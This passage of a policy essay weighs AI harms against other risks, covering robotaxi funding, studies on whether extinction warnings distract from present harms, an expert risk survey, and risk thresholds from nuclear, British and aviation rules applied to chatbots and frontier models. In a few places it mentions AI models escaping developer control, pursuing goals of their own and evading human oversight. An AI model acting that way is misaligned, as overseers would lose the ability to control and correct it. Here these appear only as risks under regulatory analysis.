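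The journalist David Zipper applies this reasoning to self-driving cars in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). He argues that even if robotaxis reduced road deaths overall, governments should not prioritize them, because other measures would probably achieve more for the money. He suggests devices that stop drivers from speeding, limits on SUV size, traffic cameras, protected bike lanes, roundabouts, and more buses and trains. Helsinki and Oslo, neither of which has robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist being killed.

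He gives no cost per life saved for any of these measures, but a rough calculation supports him on one kind of decision, whether a city should subsidize robotaxis. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, moving 100 million miles of driving to robotaxis that never killed anyone would prevent about one death. A subsidy of $1 a mile to bring this about would cost the city about $100 million. By Waymo's figures, the switch would avoid about 20 crashes that cause serious injury or death, so the city would spend roughly $5 million for each one prevented. A city with that much to spend should seriously consider roundabouts first.

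Most decisions about robotaxis are different, though, because investors pay for the cars. A mayor who bans Waymo doesn't get its money for bike lanes. Allowing the cars takes some staff time and road space, and perhaps adds congestion, but the total burden on the public is nowhere near $100 million. A measure that would be a poor use of public money can still be worth allowing when somebody else pays for it. Zipper accepts that cities can and should pursue many safety measures at once.

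Zipper's better argument is that robotaxis and roundabouts compete for political will. A council facing drivers angry about a narrower road may welcome an excuse to wait for technology to solve the problem. Companies may also use exaggerated safety claims to persuade Congress to stop states and cities from regulating the cars. Both are plausible, and either could lead to deaths. But Zipper doesn't name any city that has dropped a road project because it expected robotaxis to make the project unnecessary, so it is hard to say how much weight his argument deserves.

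### When the two aims do not compete

Suppose a senator opposes spending $2 million on tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers because heart disease kills far more people. The strength of this objection depends on where the $2 million would otherwise go. If it would stay in the general budget, refusing to fund the tests would not help heart patients. The senator would be making the same mistake as Tengs and Graham, who reallocated supposed savings from rules that had never cost anything.

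The argument also fails if the senator would not fund heart research either. The earlier test for whataboutism covers this case, because part of it is whether the speaker wants more done about the older harm. Some resources also can't be redirected, even when everyone wants to redirect them. An engineer who knows how to find faults in chatbots would need years of training to help a cardiologist.

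Even where money can be moved, anyone who wants to take it from a particular programme has to justify that choice. Heinzerling notes that Tengs and Graham shifted money only between programmes that save lives. They did not ask whether it could come from tobacco subsidies or from what Americans spend on leaf blowers. Someone who says that money for chatbot testing should go to heart disease instead likewise assumes that the government should cut testing rather than something else it pays for.

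### What a company owes its customers

Suppose a chatbot company could prevent one customer's death by fixing a fault for $7 million. By GiveWell's estimate, the same sum spent on malaria nets would prevent about 1,000 deaths. A donor with $7 million to give has a strong reason to choose the nets, but the company still has to fix the fault.

The donor is free to help anyone, so the donor's priority depends on where the money would do the most good. The company has a responsibility to its customers, because it made the product, sold it to them and profits from their use of it. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning can't defend itself by pointing out that heart disease is worse, or that it donates to a heart charity.

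Someone who thinks that only the number of lives matters may object that 1,000 children would die for the sake of one customer. The objection would be powerful if those were the only two options. But a company that says it can't afford both usually has other spending it could cut, and few companies that cite a larger problem then pay to solve it. A rule that let companies make up for customers' deaths with donations would also let any rich company buy the right to sell dangerous products.

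Cost still matters when a company is responsible for a harm. American courts deciding whether a company was negligent sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. A company might not owe its customers a repair that cost $7 billion and prevented one death. But a court would weigh that repair against the danger to those customers, and the death toll from heart disease would be irrelevant.

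A regulator with many hazards to cover and few inspectors may reasonably send them first to the largest or most easily reduced danger. The regulator can use this reasoning to defend itself against the complaint that it ignored a smaller hazard, but the company responsible for that hazard cannot.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

People who work on AI accuse one another of having the wrong priorities. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru similarly fear that speculation about extinction draws effort away from addressing biased software, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

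Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI instead of present AI. The second is that these effects distract people from current harms.

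Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both this growth and the increased worry about extinction. More investment might also pay for work on present harms. Many academics and others with no stake in AI companies, not only executives, signed the best-known public warning about extinction. These replies show that critics haven't proved their case, but they don't rule out distraction.

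Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, two with 3,000 people and one with 4,800. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

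The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and may have raised them slightly. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051), and there was no such fall in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too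 far when it takes the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Participants read only five headlines, far less than people see in years of news coverage. More importantly, they could rate every danger highly, because a high rating for one did not limit the ratings for the others. A foundation with a fixed grant budget, a legislature with time for one AI bill, and a company deciding what its safety staff will work on this month all have to choose between dangers. The experiments did not measure whether talk of extinction affects money, staff or legislation. To find out, researchers would have to track grants, job postings and hours of hearings over several years, and work out what would have happened without such talk.

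*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the arrival of Covid to test whether a new threat displaces an old one. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. If the same holds for AI, people could stay just as worried about biased software while journalists and politicians spend less time on it.

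Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that arguments about bias and jobs use up attention needed for the greater danger. The evidence for this is no better. Hoes and Gilardi's data could be used to test it, because one group read about immediate harms, but their article gives detailed estimates only for the extinction headlines. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure. If so, talking about present harms may bring people into the debate who would otherwise have stayed out of it, though they might not then support measures against extinction.

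Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, do not ask people to ignore other problems. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on their book's website, says the world is "big enough for multiple issues". People can care about several problems at once, and some policies address more than one. For example, if a law made companies let outsiders test their models, the tests could reveal both whether the models answer suicidal users badly and whether they help with biological weapons. But this doesn't settle which project a foundation should fund when a grant can pay for only one.

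### What 272 experts ranked

A foundation in that position might consult *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, from a list of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. These five risks had the highest average severity, assuming governments and companies took no new precautions.

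| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the top five, so their order means little. The last column can't be compared with a death rate, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. If the first two thresholds were equally bad, one death would be equivalent to a loss of $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

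The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by size, although the study's title refers to priorities and the research team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a survey of which risks "matter most". Saeri and colleagues write that their ranking reflects perceived danger rather than a weighing of costs and benefits, because they did not ask which remedies would work, what those would cost or how tractable each risk was. They also did not measure neglectedness.

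The survey gives a hint about tractability, because the experts also estimated the risks in a world where governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The chance of a catastrophe from competition then fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%, and the chance of one from weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine, to 12%. But the experts may have imagined quite different policies, and larger risks have more room to fall. A foundation would still need to know what each reduction would cost to tell which was the better use of its money.

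When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth, though it ranked twentieth in severity. A risk ranked that low in severity could still deserve early attention if a company can reduce it cheaply, for instance by changing how a chatbot talks to lonely teenagers.

The experts rated responsibility separately from severity, using a single rating that combined who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they gave high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave members of the public affected by AI only minimal to moderate responsibility for most risks. A developer therefore can't use the severity ranking to justify ignoring the smaller risks.

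## Setting limits on acceptable harm from deployed AI

A ranking of problems can help a government choose which to tackle first, but it doesn't show how much harm to allow from a product already in use. Regulators of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have had to decide this, and several used background mortality as a starting point. They set risk thresholds, which are stated limits on the probability or amount of harm that a regulator or company will accept, but almost no AI product has to meet such a threshold.

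### Reactors: a thousandth of the background

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for power plants in August 1986. Until the mid-1970s nobody had a good method for calculating the chance of a severe accident, so regulators relied on cautious assumptions and layers of backup. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the agency to explain how safe it expected reactors to be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, covers the debate that followed.

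The 1986 policy has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commission reasoned that so small an addition would give people living near a plant no special cause for concern, but it did not claim that an addition above 0.1% would be a significant danger.

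Accidents killed about 665 of every million Americans in 2023, so the objective for prompt deaths allows about 0.67 micromorts a year. If 10,000 people lived within a mile of a plant exactly at that limit, they could expect one such death every 150 years. In the mid-1980s the same percentage allowed only about 0.4 micromorts, because fewer Americans died in accidents. Drug overdoses account for much of the increase but are no reason to accept more danger from a reactor. Any limit set as a share of background risk loosens when that risk rises, unless the regulator fixes the number.

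The policy also states that nuclear power should pose a risk to society comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had tried to quantify this comparison. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a large reactor's yearly output. For the same amount of nuclear power, it proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

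The commission's staff use the 0.1% objectives to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, not as licensing standards. In 1990 the commission decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain for licensing, although the plants it had sampled appeared to do better than the objectives required. For everyday work the staff have more practical benchmarks, such as a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, which engineers can estimate without predicting where the wind will carry the radiation.

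The NRC kept to this position when it created a new licensing route for reactors, called Part 53, in 2026. A limit taken from the health objectives was removed from the text because, according to NRC comments on a draft, the goals apply to reactors in general and not to individual plants. Under the final rule, applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using risk measures that the agency finds acceptable, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, criticises the rule in its analysis *Part 53* for never defining "safe enough", but expects most applicants to fall back on established benchmarks.

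### Britain's two lines

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the fixed limits that British regulators use for nuclear plants. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 (100 micromorts) and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million (1 micromort). Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This duty has been in force since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

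Background risks helped determine both lines. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. It defended the lower line by pointing out that one in a million is tiny beside a person's annual chance of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. Unlike the NRC's percentage, these lines don't change when the background risk does. The upper line is lenient for a single source of danger, since American traffic exposed the average person to 108 micromorts in 2025, only slightly more than a British plant may impose on a neighbour. Much of the protection therefore comes from the duty to keep reducing the risk.

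Critics say that duty is vague and stifles innovation. The NRC now makes a similar complaint about the duty's American counterpart for radiation doses, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 it proposed removing ALARA from its regulations after more than 50 years. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports the agency's view that people had come to read the principle as a demand for ever lower doses "without a reasonable stopping point". The NRC would keep its dose limits but manage doses below them with a graded approach based on risk and circumstances. It planned to issue the final rule on December 31, 2026, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

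### Aircraft: one in a billion

Under American guidance for airliners, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies to each possible failure separately, not to the whole aircraft.

Regulators derived the figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Assuming that an aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic faults, regulators allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the figure when it revised its guidance in 2024. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so test flights could not confirm the figure. Engineers instead calculate the probability from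 the failure rates of components, many of which they can test.

### Four rules for one chatbot

These industries limit risk in four ways, often in combination: they cap it at a share of the background risk, set a fixed ceiling, require a technology to be no worse than what it replaces, or require risk to be reduced as far as is reasonable. A hypothetical chatbot with 100 million American users illustrates how much the choice matters. At the national rate of about 49,000 suicides a year, or 146 micromorts per person, 14,600 of those users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot did not exist.

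| Rule | Extra deaths a year it would allow | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the background | About 15 | The suicide rate among users |
| Britain's fixed lines | Up to 100 is broadly acceptable, and over 10,000 is unacceptable | The number of users |
| No worse than what it replaces | None, after subtracting deaths prevented | What people would otherwise have used |
| As low as reasonably practicable | No set number | What safeguards cost and achieve |

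Britain's upper line gives an absurd result here because it limits only the risk to each person, and regulators designed it for hazards that affect few people. If a plant exposed 5,000 neighbours to 100 micromorts each a year, one would die every two years on average. The same individual risk among 100 million users would mean 10,000 more suicides a year, raising their suicide rate by more than two-thirds. A product used on this scale also needs a limit on total deaths.

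The rule about replacement works best when it is clear what the product replaces, as when a robotaxi replaces a taxi. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which might replace a web search, a call to a friend, an older chatbot or nothing at all. The rule also permits a product that causes many deaths, provided it prevents as many others.

Suppose the chatbot contributes to 12 deaths a year, and an $8 million safeguard would prevent four of them. The company meets the 0.1% limit, so that rule gives it no reason to add the safeguard. ALARP would almost certainly require it, because it costs $2 million per death prevented and American agencies have commonly valued preventing a death at more than $10 million. The company would still have to estimate how many deaths the safeguard prevents, and such estimates are poor, but even a very rough one is enough when a fault is obvious and cheap to fix.

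### Why the nuclear rule does not transfer

A limit of 0.1% of background deaths would allow far more deaths from a chatbot used nationwide than from a nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a strict regulator, has used that percentage for 40 years, but it applies it to the people around one plant, where it allows one death every century or two. If every American used the chatbot, 0.1% of the country's suicides would be 49 deaths a year, and each competing company could ask for the same limit.

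Nobody could check whether a company had met the limit, either. Detecting a 0.1% change in the world suicide rate would take about 174 billion people in each group, followed for a year, by the formula used earlier for chatbot trials. Nuclear engineers also cannot observe such small risks directly, but they can calculate them from the failure rates of pumps and valves. No comparable model exists for calculating how many suicides a chatbot's answers would cause.

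Setting the limit as a share of background risk would also give the least protection to the people who most need it. If a group of users has ten times the average suicide rate, a limit of 0.1% of that group's rate would let the company add ten times more risk to each member than to an average user. The NRC's rule mostly avoids this problem because a person's risk of dying in a car crash hardly affects how vulnerable they are to a reactor accident. But the people at highest risk of suicide may also be the ones a bad answer is most likely to harm.

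### What the law requires of AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a number very close to 49, but for a different purpose. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident involving an advanced model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Even thousands of separate suicides would not meet this definition.

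The definition determines which risks a large developer must address in its published safety framework, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for them. A 1 in 10 chance of an incident that kills 60 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that kills a million both involve more than 50 deaths, though the expected toll is six in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine also applies to less of a company's conduct if its framework makes few commitments.

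New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended version, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the ban and relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

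The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than either state. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance what level of each systemic risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and not proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. Companies often leave out the safety margin, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Each company also chooses its own acceptable risk levels and defines them mainly by what a model can do. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it.

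The code also has a version of the no-worse rule. A company may test less for a particular risk, and need not bring in outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk was acceptable. This saves effort on minor updates, but it depends on the reference model having been judged correctly. A similar model with many more users could also cause more harm in total.

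Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher safety standard for self-driving cars than that of the average driver. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. But no crash database records which drivers were careful and competent, so regulators will have to judge much of this from how a car behaves in particular situations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect from the second half of 2027.

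### Capability thresholds

AI companies limit themselves mainly through capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt once a model has them. Companies can test for abilities much more easily than they can estimate deaths. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, for example, included a model that could produce a generation's worth of progress in AI models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

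The NRC's benchmark for core damage is a similar substitute. Engineers have linked core damage to deaths by studying how often it would lead to a release of radiation and how many people a release would kill. AI companies haven't made a comparable connection. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the company frameworks they reviewed showed in advance why its thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk within what the company considered tolerable. Nor did any company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

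Some AI companies specify in their frameworks how much harm would be too much. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company stated what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals of its own, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

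Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, then models how an ability could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would reach the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack, and 100 groups attempt one each year. Each attempt may then have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the capability threshold is the test result at which experts think a model would raise the chance to that level. If the number of groups rose to 1,000, the same model would bring the yearly risk to about 1%. To stay within the limit, the capability threshold would have to be reset to match a chance of about 1 in 1,000,000 per attempt. A company that tracks only its model's abilities would not see that this change was needed.

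Laws often rely on an even rougher substitute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies from 10²⁶. Koessler and colleagues consider training computation useful for choosing which models to examine, but not for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Should there be numerical limits on risk?

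Koessler and colleagues made an early case for limits on risk itself. A numerical limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. If the same limit covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, the company is less likely to spend heavily on one while neglecting a larger danger from the other. A risk limit also leaves engineers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, which a rule requiring a particular filter would not.

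The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers do not fully understand why models fail, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

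Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, treat weak risk estimates as a reason to build in caution. They doubt that an estimate for a rare catastrophe can set a clear limit, since its range may be very wide. But they argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with safety margins and a stated base case for measuring any increase in risk.

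A safety margin works if the possible error in risk estimates is moderate. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and estimates may be ten times too low, a company would have to show that its risk is at most 1 in 100,000. If they may be a thousand times too low, it would have to show at most 1 in 10 million. No developer could do that today for the most serious AI risks, so the margin would amount to a ban. Some people would support a ban on a technology if nobody can say how dangerous it might be. Others would reply that a ban would also lead to deaths if AI would have sped up medical research. More research on estimation could reduce the error, but until then a regulator has to decide whether it would be worse to ban a safe system or allow a dangerous one.

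A company that may release its model only if the estimated risk is below a limit also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them can easily steer the overall estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates. These measures would help, but they require expertise that few governments have.

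It is also hard to agree on where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels set the threshold at 1 in a billion. The activities differ, but probably not enough to justify a factor of 100,000. Shipping regulators have tried to base their limits on benefits, using the ratio of risk to company revenue from aviation. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Counting deaths would also leave out some of the harms that Raman and colleagues want thresholds to cover, such as large-scale discrimination.

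Disagreement about the number is a weaker objection than it seems, because a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk on everyone else's behalf. Leaving that level unstated makes it harder to challenge. The poor quality of the estimates is a better reason for caution, and the NRC's experience suggests how much caution is appropriate. The agency had engineering models, decades of operating data and a few hundred similar machines worldwide, but it still refused to license individual plants by their calculated death risk. It did find the goals useful for judging its regulations. Legislators could now use a numerical goal for AI catastrophes in the same way, to judge whether testing and security rules are anywhere near strict enough.

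Regulators can set numerical limits on harms that people can count. Robotaxi fleets soon drive far enough for a fair test of their serious crash rate, so a city could make a maximum rate a condition of the licence. Harms from flying are also easy to count, but many other harms from AI are harder to count, which is one reason it is difficult to turn the public's wish for AI to be as safe as commercial aviation into a rule.

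### Why one number is not enough

Even a well-chosen limit on total expected deaths can permit things that most people would reject. Koopman's requirements for self-driving cars were one response to this problem, and older industries have found others.

Consent is the easiest factor to build into a limit. Britain's upper limit on the annual risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers in hazardous jobs and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Workers are paid, trained and able to leave, at least in principle, while a plant's neighbours get none of this. The tenfold difference is a policy judgement, and is far smaller than the thousandfold ratio Starr inferred from accident statistics. A city could similarly set a stricter limit on the risk robotaxis pose to pedestrians than to passengers.

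A limit on the average person's risk does not protect a small group that bears most of the harm. The 15 deaths that the 0.1% rule allows would add an average of 0.15 micromorts per person across 100 million users. If all 15 occurred among 150,000 lonely teenagers, each teenager would face 100 micromorts, which is Britain's upper limit for the public. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed limiting the risk to the most exposed individuals as well as the risk to society. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a separate limit for children and for people who have shown signs of suicidal thinking.

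Small risks from many sources add up, so their total needs a limit. American regulators used to set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same but let companies accept more of one danger if they reduced another. The aviation rule instead divides an overall figure among 100 possible faults. Nobody has set a total limit for AI. If ten developers each kept their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 3% over 30 years. Only a government could divide an overall allowance between competitors, and it would have to decide whether a new company gets a share or must buy one.

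It is also unclear how to add up different risks from the same model. Ziosi and colleagues describe a traditional principle under which an increase in one risk is acceptable if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. They ask whether this can work when one risk is a cyberattack and another is a loss of privacy, and whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would keep re-estimating a deployed system's risk and restrict the system when the estimate nears a "risk budget". This could catch changes that a test before release would miss, but someone would still have to set the budget.

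Catastrophes need their own limit because individual risk can be low even when everyone might die at once. A yearly extinction risk of one in a million would expose each person to 1 micromort a year, which is broadly acceptable by the British standard. But it amounts to about 8,200 expected deaths a year, and extinction would leave nobody to recover. Many regulators therefore set a "societal" limit alongside the individual one, which requires accidents that kill more people to be rarer. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills ten.

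The advisory committee's 1980 proposal was slightly stricter. It raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths counted as about 4,000. If all 8.2 billion people died, the same formula would count each death almost 100 times. But the committee was considering reactor accidents, and there is no particular reason to use 1.2 for human extinction, where the loss of all future generations may matter more than any adjustment to the number of deaths.

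Whatever weight a government chose, it could not now verify that a developer's chance of causing extinction was below one in a million, or even one in a thousand. In practice, the limit would have to be a condition on capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an independent regulator that its safeguards would work before building or releasing a system with certain abilities, such as evading human oversight.
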